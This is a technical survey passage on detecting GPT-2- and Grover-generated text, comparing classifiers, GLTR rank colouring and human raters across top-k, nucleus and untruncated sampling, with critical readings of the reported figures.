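OpenAI's strongest detector started from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled human and GPT-2 texts. It detected text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 95% accuracy, and its accuracy passed 90% with only about 100 tokens (roughly 70 English words). Fine-tuning RoBERTa worked better than fine-tuning a GPT-2 model of the same size. This partly contradicted the developers of the news generator Grover, who had argued that the best detector is the generator itself. OpenAI still considered 95% too low for a detector to work on its own.

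That 95% depends on which sampling method produced the training texts. Solaiman and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model size and sampling method and tested it on all the others. These are the results for two detectors trained and tested on text from the largest model:

| Trained on | Tested on untruncated | Tested on top-k, $k=40$ | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
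| Top-k, $k=40$ | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

Each test had 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts, so 50.2% is roughly chance, but the detector got that score by calling almost every text human. On the top-k test it made only about 90 mistakes in 10,000, so it wrongly flagged at most about 90 human texts. If the human texts were the same in each test, it must have labelled at least 4,900 of them correctly in the untruncated test too. It gave 5,020 correct answers there in total, so it caught at most about 2% of the machine texts. The detector had learned to call a text human unless it showed traces of top-k sampling, which untruncated text lacked. By the same arithmetic, its 73.3% score means it caught a little under half of the nucleus texts.

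The second row also needs care, because "nucleus" covers a range of settings in this experiment. OpenAI drew $p$ at random between 0.8 and 1.0 for these samples, and $p=1$ cuts nothing off. The training texts therefore ranged from noticeably truncated to practically untruncated, so it isn't surprising that a detector trained on them could handle both neighbouring settings. The experiment does not show whether a detector trained only at, say, $p=0.9$ would have transferred as well. The 73.3% is also hard to interpret, because it may average a high catch rate at low $p$ with a very low one near $p=1$.

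Training on untruncated text gave results in between. A detector trained on the 774-million-parameter model's untruncated output scored 98.2% on other untruncated text from that model, 81.1% on its top-k text and 87.4% on its nucleus text. OpenAI trained the detectors it eventually released on a mixture of untruncated and nucleus samples.

These results also come from long texts of 510 tokens, so the detector would probably do worse on a short comment.

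### GLTR: showing the ranks to a reader

With GLTR, a person decides whether a text is machine-written. The tool is based on the assumption that most systems sample from the head of the distribution, the few tokens with high probability under the model, so a machine-written text should contain few unlikely tokens.

The tool colours each token by its rank, from green for the most likely to purple for the least likely, and shows three histograms above the text. The first counts the tokens in each colour, the second compares the probability of each chosen word with that of the model's top prediction, and the third plots the entropy of the predictions. Hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions at that position.

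The public version of GLTR offered two scoring models, the smallest GPT-2 and BERT, which predicts a hidden word from its surroundings. For BERT, GLTR hides each word in turn and supplies the 30 words on either side. Gehrmann and colleagues show that GPT-2's continuation in a well-known sample about unicorns in the Andes has no purple words and very few red ones, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract have many more of both.

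To check that the colours carried information, they also trained a logistic regression on the share of tokens in each colour. The data were only 50 documents from each of six sources. The machine sources were GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, GPT-2 with top-k at 40, and *Heliograf*, the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system. The human sources were children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. The classifier was trained on four sources and tested on the other two.

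| Feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.63 |
| Average probability under GPT-2 | 0.71 |
| Share of tokens in each colour, GPT-2 | 0.87 |
| Share of tokens in each colour, BERT | 0.85 |

BERT detected machine text nearly as well as GPT-2 did, so the method did not need the model that wrote the text. Much of the difference between human and machine text was in words outside the top 100 predictions, which human writers used 2.41 times as often as the machine sources did.

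The low score for word counts doesn't contradict OpenAI's 93% to 97%, because the two tests used different data. OpenAI trained its classifier on a quarter of a million web documents and tested it on more of the same kind. Here the word counts came from 200 documents, and the test texts came from sources absent from the training data, with different subjects and so different words. The design may also favour the rank buckets, because a scientific abstract is likely to contain more words that GPT-2 rates as improbable than an ordinary web page does. Ippolito and colleagues later got much weaker results from the same rank buckets when the human and machine texts both resembled ordinary web pages.

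In the experiment with readers, 35 students in a language-processing class each judged five texts without the colours and then five with them. They had 90 seconds to decide. Each set held two *New York Times* paragraphs, two GPT-2 texts sampled at temperature 0.7 and one text by *Heliograf*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

Three of every five texts were fake, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%, more than the class managed unaided. The students judged 56% of the texts to be real when only 40% were, and they mistook *Heliograf*'s texts for real ones more often than GPT-2's. The 18-point gain is large, but some of it may be due to practice or instruction, because the coloured round always came second and followed a short tutorial. Every GPT-2 text was sampled at a low temperature, where the head of the distribution is most overused, so the study doesn't show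 how much the colours would help with nucleus or untruncated samples.

Gehrmann and colleagues note that in the unicorn text the model keeps repeating the name "Pérez" and never switches to "he", which they regard as typical of machine text. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's word counts, in which Clark and colleagues found too many pronouns and too few names. Both can be true, since a name that has already appeared becomes likely and survives truncation, while a new name often doesn't.

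### Measuring repetition on purpose

Fröhling and Zubiaga came closest to building a detector for repetition itself in *Feature-based detection of automated language models* (2021). They turned known weaknesses of generated text into features, including a group that measures how much a text repeats itself. This group includes the share of words that are common or unique, and the overlap between consecutive sentences in runs of one, two and three words. They computed the same overlap for parts of speech, which picks up sentences built to the same pattern. Another feature measures repetition around the word "and", because researchers had reported that models join a phrase to itself.

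Other features describe grammar, named entities, coherence, readability and formatting. A small neural network combined all the features. The next table gives the network's accuracy on OpenAI's samples from the smallest and largest GPT-2, next to a word-count baseline like OpenAI's. The "lexical diversity" row evidently covers the word shares, and the last row the overlaps.

| Detector | Untruncated, smallest | Untruncated, largest | Top-k, smallest | Top-k, largest |
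|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hand-made features | 89.7% | 75.9% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| Word counts | 85.5% | 71.0% | 95.9% | 91.5% |
| Both combined | 91.8% | 78.2% | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| Lexical diversity only | 79.2% | 67.8% | 82.1% | 75.6% |
| Repetition only | 78.5% | 65.2% | 73.9% | 70.7% |

Word counts worked better on top-k text, and the hand-made features worked better on untruncated text. Repetition features alone performed well above chance in every setting but were never the best single group. On the smallest model, they worked better on untruncated text than on top-k text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that top-k detectors succeed because top-k text repeats phrases. Plain counts of characters, words and sentences did about as well as lexical diversity (82.2% on the smallest model's untruncated text), so these detectors may have partly learned document length and layout.

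These detectors did not carry over between sampling methods. A detector trained on the largest model's top-k text had an AUROC of 0.932 on that text and 0.322 on the same model's untruncated text. A detector trained on the untruncated text had an AUROC of 0.836 on that text and 0.382 on the top-k text. Fröhling and Zubiaga conclude that different sampling methods leave different flaws. An AUROC this far below 0.5 also means that the detector tended to rank machine text as more human than human writing, as Binoculars did. Its score places top-k text on one side of human writing and untruncated text on the other, as perplexity does.

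Their GPT-3 samples, generated with nucleus sampling at $p=0.85$, resemble top-k text more than untruncated text. A detector trained on them had an AUROC of 0.749 on the largest GPT-2's top-k text and 0.316 on its untruncated text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the training set had only 1,604 machine texts and the generators differ, but Grover's nucleus-sampled news articles showed a similar pattern.

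Training on all the GPT-2 samples at once helped with the reversal, but accuracy on the largest model's top-k text dropped from 85.8% to 68.2%. Fröhling and Zubiaga suspected that a single classifier learns a separate sub-detector for each source, and suggested building those sub-detectors explicitly and combining them.

Hand-made style features are still in use. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (2025) uses them to separate machine text from human text and to look for markers of particular language models.

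### Why common words, and why not loops

The repetition that early detectors picked up was mostly the repeated use of a narrow vocabulary. Loops could not have helped them much, because a loop detector does hardly better than guessing on top-k text at $k=40$, where OpenAI's word-count detector was at least 93% accurate.

Word counts suited the samplers then in use. Most GPT-2 samples available to researchers came from top-k sampling with k = 40 or from a lowered temperature, and both shift probability towards words that are already common. A few hundred words of such text contain many small excesses of common words, which a linear classifier can add up. The method runs on an ordinary computer and needs enough labelled examples, but not the generator or any other language model. Its reliance on examples is also a weakness, because the classifier learns excesses specific to the sampler that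 produced the examples.

Of these detectors, only Fröhling and Zubiaga's measured repeated phrases directly, through the overlap between sentences. The spam classifier of Lavergne and colleagues measured how concentrated a text's vocabulary was, using Simpson's index and the ratio of running words to distinct words. OpenAI's logistic regression captured repetition only through word frequencies. A phrase that occurs five times raises the counts of its words, but scattering the same word pairs around the text would raise them just as much. With the probability threshold and GLTR, a repeated phrase appears as a run of predictable words, as would a cliché or a familiar quotation.

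It is harder to tell which features the RoBERTa classifier used, because it learned them from the labelled texts and OpenAI did not report them. Phrase repetition was probably not its main cue, since with suitable training it scored above 94% on untruncated text, which repeats phrases about as rarely as human writing.

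## One model, three sampling methods, trained classifiers and human raters

In *Human and Automatic Detection of Generated Text* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested both classifiers and people on text from three sampling methods. They retitled the 2020 revision *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, after its main result. By contrast, OpenAI tested its detectors without human readers, and Gehrmann and colleagues gave their readers GPT-2 text generated at only one low temperature.

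### The experiment

GPT-2 Large generated 250,000 texts with each of three methods: untruncated sampling, top-k with $k=40$, and nucleus sampling with $p=0.96$. The researchers paired each set with 250,000 excerpts of web text similar to GPT-2's training data, then dropped everything shorter than 192 tokens, which left just over 200,000 texts per group. Because the generated and human texts both resembled ordinary web pages, a classifier could not tell them apart by genre, such as news versus fiction.

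They built each dataset in two forms. GPT-2 wrote without a prompt in one, and in the other it continued a single word taken from a human text, which the researchers call priming. They also cut the texts to ten lengths between 2 and 192 tokens. This made sixty datasets, and they fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier on each.

For the longest texts they added simpler detectors. One was a logistic regression on word counts. Another used GLTR's four rank buckets, and a variant of it used fifty buckets of 1,000 ranks each. The last detector computed a text's total probability under GPT-2 and checked whether it was closer to the machine average or the human average. The table gives accuracy on primed texts of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 0.50. The last column gives the accuracy of university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group.

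| Sampling method | BERT | Word counts | Four rank buckets | Fifty rank buckets | Total probability | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.96$ | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untruncated | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The word-count classifier scored 19 points lower on nucleus-sampled text than on top-k text, losing about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, while BERT scored only 7 points lower. Removing truncation altogether lowered the word-count classifier's score by just one more point. Most of the difference between top-k and nucleus text could therefore be detected without using word order.

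BERT's 0.88 accuracy on top-k text understates how well it separated human from machine text, because its AUROC there was 0.99 and its cutoff was in the wrong place. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow about 95% accuracy with the best cutoff.

The results for the rank buckets are harder to accept. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the difference from GLTR's much better result to GLTR's mix of genres, but that can't fully explain the top-k result. The same GPT-2 model wrote and scored the texts, so nearly every token in a top-k text should have ranked among its first 40 predictions, while most human passages of this length contain several tokens ranked far lower. A rank classifier should have separated the two almost perfectly. Some step, perhaps converting between BERT's tokens and GPT-2's, may have disturbed the ranks. The total-probability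 detector may have been affected too, since OpenAI's similar one reached at least 81.8% on top-k text. These columns are therefore weak evidence of how well token ranks can distinguish human from machine text.

### Why top-k text overuses common words

Top-k sampling can make common words much more likely when the 40 most probable tokens hold only part of the probability. Nucleus sampling at 0.96 always keeps at least 96% of the probability, so rescaling can multiply a token's probability by at most $1/0.96$, or about 1.04.

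Nucleus sampling removes up to 4% of the probability, or about eight tokens in a passage of 192. But those tokens would have come from thousands of different rare words. Most human passages also lack any given one of these words, so its absence barely affects a count.

Ippolito and colleagues write that top-k sampling puts up to 80% of its mass on the 500 most common tokens, while human text and the other two methods need at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share. Their discussion seems to describe whole texts, but according to its caption, the graph behind these numbers covers only the first token generated in each text. Fröhling and Zubiaga later repeated the result as a property of machine-generated language in general, which is more than the graph shows.

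In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) give better evidence about whole texts. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on short stories by Reddit users and generated 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of $k$, from 1 to the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They then divided the number of different words in each story by the total number of words. This ratio was 60% for human stories, and GPT-2 reached it only at about $k=2000$. GPT-2 reached the human level for pairs of words at $k=800$ and for triples at $k=600$.

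Matching human word rarity required a larger $k$. Ippolito and colleagues cite the storytelling study by See and colleagues for the claim that $k$ must be about 1,000 to match human use of rare words and of words other than "the", "of" and the like. But See and colleagues report that neither measure reaches the human level until $k$ is close to the size of the vocabulary. By either account, $k=40$ is far too small to match human text on these measures. Low values of $k$ also produced too many verbs and pronouns and too few nouns, adjectives and proper nouns, which agrees with OpenAI's findings on top-k text.

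GPT-2 was trained on 45 times as much text as an older story generator, but at equal $k$ its stories were almost as repetitive. Both models repeated themselves at close to human rates when they sampled from the full vocabulary, so See and colleagues attribute the repetition to the sampling method. They used no human raters. They also note that stories generated at high $k$ lacked common sense and coherence across sentences, so a large $k$ restores human word statistics but also brings back the model's mistakes.

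Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, also found that the traces of sampling lie in word choice. They trained classifiers to identify which setting a news generator had used. Given text from $p=0.95$, 0.85 and 0.75, a classifier that averaged word representations, ignoring word order, was right 69% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A small Transformer, which does use word order, reached 70%. But they trained every classifier from scratch. In the GPT-2 experiment, BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of English text, beat word counts by 21 points on nucleus text, so some traces do depend on how words fit together, though it is unknown which ones BERT used.

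### The first word of an unprompted text

When GPT-2 generates without a priming text, it starts from the same context every time, so top-k sampling with $k=40$ always picks the first token from the same 40 options. A classifier can memorise these options. BERT detected unprimed top-k texts of just two tokens with nearly 90% accuracy, but one word of priming cut that to about 65%.

A simple rule comes close to the higher figure. Suppose a detector calls a text machine-written whenever its first token is one of the 40. It then catches every machine text and wrongly flags the share $h$ of human texts that happen to start with one of them. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

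$$1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

so the rule alone would reach 90% if one human text in five began with a listed token.

Priming removes the fixed list because the 40 options now depend on the word supplied. The 2019 version gives up to $40^2$, or 1,600, possible openings. That looks too low, since the priming word comes from human writing and can be almost anything. Each priming word has 40 continuations, which is a lot to memorise.

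Priming affected the other methods much less. Nucleus sampling chose among 3,075 tokens at the first step of an unprimed text, and untruncated sampling always chooses from the whole vocabulary. For both, BERT's accuracy rose gradually from about 55% on the shortest texts to about 80% at 192 tokens. On top-k text, it levelled off quickly, at over 93% without priming and about 6 points lower with it.

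This cue comes mostly from the experimental setup. People normally give a model a prompt, so a detector that had learned the 40 possible opening tokens would lose that advantage in ordinary use. The primed results are the better guide, although their one-word prompt is still much shorter than most.

### Training on one method and testing on another

The researchers also tested each 192-token BERT classifier on text from the other two sampling methods. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and half the texts in each test were human.

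| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Nucleus | 78.8 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Untruncated | 48.5 | 62.0 | 79.3 |
| All three mixed | 88.1 | 74.4 | 72.5 |

The top-k and mixed rows come from the 2020 version. The other two rows come from the 2019 version, where the top-k row was 87.6, 57.7 and 42.5. The mixed row averages five training runs, which differed by about a point.

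A score of 43.8 is worse than guessing, so the detector must have flagged human texts more often than untruncated machine texts, by about 12 percentage points. It had learned that common words indicate a machine, and GPT-2's untruncated output uses slightly more rare words than human writing does. The detector trained on untruncated text failed in the opposite direction. On the top-k test, where half the texts were machine-written, its average estimate of the probability that a text came from a machine was 3%.

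OpenAI's transfer tests had shown the same failure and the same advantage for training on nucleus text, but those tests varied $p$ between 0.8 and 1. Here the detector was trained only on nucleus text with $p=0.96$ and still performed almost as well on the other two sampling methods, so varying $p$ in the training data was not essential. However, $p=0.96$ is close to untruncated sampling, and the result may not hold for a detector trained only at $p=0.8$.

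Compared with training on nucleus text alone, training on mixed samples lowered the average score over the three tests by about a point and the worst score by 5 points. It raised the score on top-k text by 9 points but lowered it by 7 on nucleus text and 5 on untruncated text. Solaiman and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that mixing samples improved their detector.

### What the human raters did

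Human judges first read 16 tokens of a passage and said whether a person or a computer had "possibly" or "definitely" written it. The passage then grew in steps to 192 tokens, and the judges could revise their answer each time.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did no better than chance. Half of the passages were machine-generated, yet over 70% of the workers' "definitely" votes were for human. The trained students averaged 71.4% accuracy on full-length passages, and the best of them exceeded 85%. Two students judging the same passage agreed only 59% of the time, and students needed more text to decide on "machine" than on "human".

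The students recognised nucleus text most accurately and top-k text least accurately, while BERT and the word-count classifier were most accurate on top-k text. But both the students and the classifiers were more accurate on nucleus text than on untruncated text.

There are too few human judgments to rank all three methods reliably. Twenty-two students made 475 judgments, but only 75 were of top-k text and 74 of nucleus text. If the judgments were independent, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. On that assumption, the 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus sampling is about two and a half times its standard error, but the gaps of 6 and 7 points between untruncated text and the other two could easily be due to chance.

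Larger studies support the finding that truncation makes machine-generated text harder for people to spot. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time and guessed where a person's writing gave way to GPT-2's. A perfect guess earned 5 points, and random guessing averaged about 1.3. On stories, players averaged 2.50 against untruncated text, 1.65 against nucleus text at $p=0.4$ and 1.48 against greedy decoding. The order was the same for news, but the gaps were smaller. Greedy text would probably have been easier to spot without the researchers' repetition penalty, which suppresses loops.

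These differences take a lot of data to see. *RoFT* (2020), a pilot of the same game, collected 180 judgments per value of $p$ and found no visible link between $p$ and players' success. In a later round by Dugan and colleagues, with 139 to 288 judgments per setting, GPT-2's untruncated text again scored highest, but the margins of error overlapped.

### Why people and classifiers disagree

When untruncated sampling draws an unlikely word, the sentence may contradict itself or wander off topic, and readers notice. Dugan and colleagues asked players to give a reason whenever they called a sentence machine-written. The three most reliable reasons were errors of common sense, irrelevance and contradiction of an earlier sentence. In a recipe, for example, a step might add cream that isn't among the ingredients. Bad grammar was the least reliable reason, and "generic" text was also a poor one.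 That matters for top-k sampling because overusing common words would make text seem generic to a reader.

*Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) describes the same contrast in stories. The researchers found nucleus-sampled stories vivid but prone to sudden changes of topic. Some top-k stories stayed on topic for several paragraphs and seemed almost human, but they were dull and relied on very common word pairings. Others were incoherent. The researchers based these judgments on their own reading rather than a blind test.

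Word counts miss errors of sense, such as the missing cream, but show an excess of common words that no reader would count. Truncation removes the unlikely words that cause those errors, and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining words creates the excess.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, built the HUSE score around this division. Human judges miss a lack of variety, so a model that copied its training data could still get good ratings. Perplexity detects this problem but penalises occasional bad sentences too little.

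### How far the comparison reaches

The experiment used one model, one language and one setting for each method. Top-k sampling kept 40 tokens at each position, while nucleus sampling kept well over 500 on average, so the results compare heavy truncation with light truncation at least as much as they compare the two methods. Ippolito and colleagues say further tests are needed to show whether some values of $k$ and $p$ give equally detectable text. They suspect that $p$ would have to be much lower than 0.92 before people found nucleus text clearly more human than untruncated text.

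Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested several settings per method on the same size of GPT-2. They collected over 38,000 paired ratings of 30-token continuations and compared methods at equal entropy, or variety in the output. Raters liked top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling about equally over a wide range of entropy. Nucleus sampling won only when variety was low, with top-k second. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) also found that the three methods performed similarly once tuned to equal diversity. Raters judged quality rather than authorship, so neither study directly tests detection. Still, the results make it likely that much of the gap in human raters' results between $k=40$ and $p=0.96$ came from the amount of truncation.

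Later studies found that people do not always lose to classifiers, although readers did worse when GPT-3 arrived. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained evaluators performed at chance on GPT-3's text, and brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists a more recent study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. But experience with the models makes a great difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that the majority vote of five people who often write with language models misjudged only 1 of 300 articles, which beat most of the automatic detectors they tried.

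Automatic detection no longer has to rely on frequencies alone either. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current language models who had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written documents, level with the specialised detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The models also quote the passages behind each verdict, so a reader can check whether it rests on an error in meaning or a stylistic habit, which BERT's scores did not allow.

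## Grover news articles: detecting that unlikely words are missing

BERT detected nucleus-sampled text much better than word counts did, but the GPT-2 experiment did not show which traces BERT used. One possible trace is that truncated text lacks the unlikely words that people occasionally use. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that a detector can pick up this absence if it models language much as the generator does. They tested the idea with Grover, a language model they built to write news articles and then turned into a detector of its own output.

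### A news generator turned into a detector

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Zellers and colleagues trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news websites. It treats an article as a set of fields (website, date, authors, headline and body) and can write any of them from the others, so a user can supply a headline and get a matching article. Raters gave articles from known propaganda sites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's rewrites of them 2.42.

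Nucleus sampling was the main method in these experiments. According to a footnote, which gives no figures, it produced better and less detectable articles in early tests than alternatives such as top-k. In one version of the paper, the search covered $k$ values of 1, 20 and 40 and $p$ values from 0.9 to 1. Judging by later measurements on other models by Garcés Arias and colleagues, $k=40$ truncates about as heavily as $p=0.9$, so most of the $p$ values truncate less than any of the $k$ values. As with GPT-2, nucleus sampling may therefore owe its advantage over top-k partly to lighter truncation.

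To build the detector, the researchers added a classification layer to Grover and trained it on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 generated ones, then tested it on 8,000 more. All the human articles were from April 2019, after Grover's training data ended. The detector started from a copy of the model saved after 700,000 training steps, while the generator was trained for 800,000, so the two were similar but not identical. For each pairing of generator and detector, the paper reports accuracy at the sampling setting that was hardest for that detector on a separate set of articles.

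### Untruncated articles drift away from human writing

If a model's probabilities matched those of human writing, its untruncated samples would be as predictable as human text at any length. Zellers and colleagues tested this by using the largest Grover model to measure perplexity, averaged at each position in the article body. Untruncated samples had higher perplexity than human articles, and the gap widened as the articles went on. With nucleus sampling at $p=0.96$, perplexity was lower and grew much less.

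They blame exposure bias, the problem that a model trained only on human text never learns to continue its own output. One odd word makes the context slightly unlike the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable and another odd word is more likely.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured a similar drift in GPT-2. Its perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long generations. They also proved that a model can predict each word very accurately and still drift far over a whole text.

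Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied base models, which have learned only to predict text, with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the models' predictions kept getting more uncertain over texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and this drift was about as fast in large models as in small ones. On computer code, the drift shrank as models grew.

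Their explanation starts from words that a model has seen only once in training, which are likely to derail it if it generates them. Suppose word frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and the model trains on $m$ words. The chance of generating such a word then shrinks in proportion to

$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

For the code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, so the power is −1/3 and a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as much data. For the stories, $\alpha$ was about 1.11, so the power is −0.10 and the same reduction takes about ten billion times as much. The model is deliberately simple, and Cao and colleagues say it needs testing on more datasets.

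Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. Cao and colleagues found that this training lowers uncertainty, and that text from the largest tuned models could be more predictable than human text. A detector that looked for drift toward less predictable text would then be looking for the wrong change.

There is also evidence that exposure bias does little damage. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had a model continue either a real Wikipedia passage or one of its own. Starting from real text improved standard quality and variety scores by less than 1%, and the benefit was nearly the same for 20-word and 60-word passages. The model soon produced reasonable text even when continuing real passages whose words had been shuffled.

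These results are compatible with Grover's drift. The scores that He and colleagues used mostly count short phrases shared with human text, and a text can keep such phrases while becoming harder to predict. Their passages were also much shorter than a news article, so there was less text over which to drift.

### Truncated articles never contain a word from the tail

Truncation limits the drift but leaves a trace of its own, because nucleus text never contains a word from the tail, outside the kept set. Suppose a human writer picks a word from inside that set with probability $p$. Two words in a row both fall inside it with probability $p \times p$, and for a text of $n$ tokens

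$$P(\text{no tail word in } n \text{ tokens}) = p^n$$

Zellers and colleagues point out that the probability of a human text of $n$ tokens containing no tail word, $p^n$, goes to zero as the text gets longer. With $p=0.96$, it is $0.96^{100}$, or about 1.7%, at 100 tokens and 0.04% at 192. A detector that flagged every text without a tail word would therefore catch all nucleus text and wrongly flag only this share of human texts. The table shows how fast the share falls.

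| $p$ | Tail words expected in 100 human tokens | Human texts with none, 100 tokens | Human texts with none, 192 tokens | Tokens needed for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | under 0.001% | 44 |
| 0.94 | 6 | 0.2% | under 0.001% | 75 |
| 0.96 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 113 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 13% | 2.1% | 228 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 15% | 459 |

One of the formula's three assumptions is that people choose tail words as often as the model predicts. Garcés Arias and colleagues later found this roughly true on average. They also found that the kept set usually holds slightly more probability than $p$, because the last word added pushes the total past the threshold. At $p=0.95$ it held about 0.96, so the false-alarm rate at 100 tokens would be between 0.6% and 1.7%.

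The formula also treats words as independent, which would be fine if the model's tail probability were right in every context. But it is right only on average, and tail words probably cluster in texts with many unusual names, quotations or slang. If half of human texts have 2% tail words and the other half 6%, the average is still 4%, but the share of 100-token texts with no tail word rises from 1.7% to 6.7%, and the share of 192-token texts with none rises from 0.04% to 1%.

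In practice, the hardest assumption to meet is that the detector knows the generator's distribution. If the detector uses a different model, some words in a nucleus-sampled text would seem to come from the tail. If 2% of the words did, compared with 4% in human writing, a 192-token passage would contain about four apparent tail words, while a human passage of the same length would contain about eight. Because individual texts vary around those averages, the best cutoff would classify only about 80% of them correctly.

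### Detection was hardest between the two extremes

A detector can use the drift at $p=1$ and the absence of unlikely words at low $p$. Zellers and colleagues varied $p$ for the largest Grover and found that detectors did worst in between, at roughly 0.92 to 0.98 depending on the detector. The caption to their graph gives 0.92 to 0.96. They tested values 0.02 apart, so the edges of the range are approximate.

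The value of $p$ that made detection hardest was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for the Grover model of the same size. Lowering $p$ removes more tail words, which should help any detector that can detect their absence. It seems to have given BERT little extra information, and Zellers and colleagues interpret this as evidence that BERT's predictions differ too much from Grover's for BERT to identify the tail words.

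This range applies to one family of news models and the detectors of 2019, and it depends on how much a detector can extract from each trace. An ideal detector would still easily detect the missing tail in a long article at $p=0.96$. At 500 tokens, the rule above would wrongly flag fewer than one human article in 500 million, yet the best trained detector misclassified about one article in twelve. That classifier evidently did not apply anything like the exact rule. It had to learn what truncated text looks like from 10,000 examples, and it classified each article as a whole without checking each word against a cutoff.

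### Why Grover detected Grover better than BERT did

On articles by the largest Grover, the largest Grover detector was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for BERT-Large. Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover might be best at this because "it is the best at knowing where the tail is". If so, a detector needs predictions close to the generator's, and developers who keep a generator private also withhold the best defence against it. Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing such models on this basis.

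However, that comparison is between a detector with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 340 million. Grover-Large, with 355 million, reached 79.5%, so about half of the gap of nearly 24 points disappears when the detectors are similar in size.

The remaining 11.5 points could have several causes. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT further on their news collection, but only for 50,000 steps of 256 sequences. The largest Grover detector was trained for 700,000 steps of 512, or 28 times as many sequences. Grover also processes text from left to right, the order in which the generator produces it, while BERT uses the context on both sides of each word. Zellers and colleagues suggest that the traces may be easiest to detect from left to right.

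Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same size, even though RoBERTa splits text into tokens differently. This is evidence against the idea that a generator must be its own best detector. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found that a detector's success did not depend critically on having a similar size to the generator or the same training data. Smaller models were better at detecting text from many different generators.

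The number of labelled examples may explain part of this disagreement. A detector trained on enough text from one generator's truncated sampling can learn to recognize that text even if its initial probabilities differ from the generator's, and OpenAI had published hundreds of thousands of GPT-2 samples. Grover's detectors had only 5,000 generated articles to learn from, so starting with probabilities similar to the generator's probably helped them more.

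Even Grover needed enough examples. When its only examples were a few articles from the largest model, its accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. With 16 to 256 of those articles, and the rest of its 5,000 examples from Grover-Large, it reached about 78%.

The Grover detector is good at recognising Grover's own text, but according to the survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), the released version did poorly on text from other generators.

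### What word counts can't see

Whether a word belongs to the tail depends on its context. "Floor" is an ordinary word, but it would be a surprising choice after "the prime minister resigned from the", so nucleus sampling might well exclude it there while allowing it in an article about carpets. Over a long text, "floor" can occur at about its normal rate even though it never appears where it would be unexpected. Counting words would not reveal this, so a detector needs a model that estimates how likely each word was in its context.

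Detecting nucleus sampling thus takes more computation than detecting top-k sampling. A word list and a linear classifier can measure how much top-k sampling overuses common words, but detecting that unlikely words are missing requires a language model, preferably one whose predictions resemble the generator's. Ippolito and colleagues, who took their setting of $p=0.96$ from Grover, found that their word-count classifier did much worse on GPT-2 text generated with nucleus sampling than on text generated with top-k sampling.

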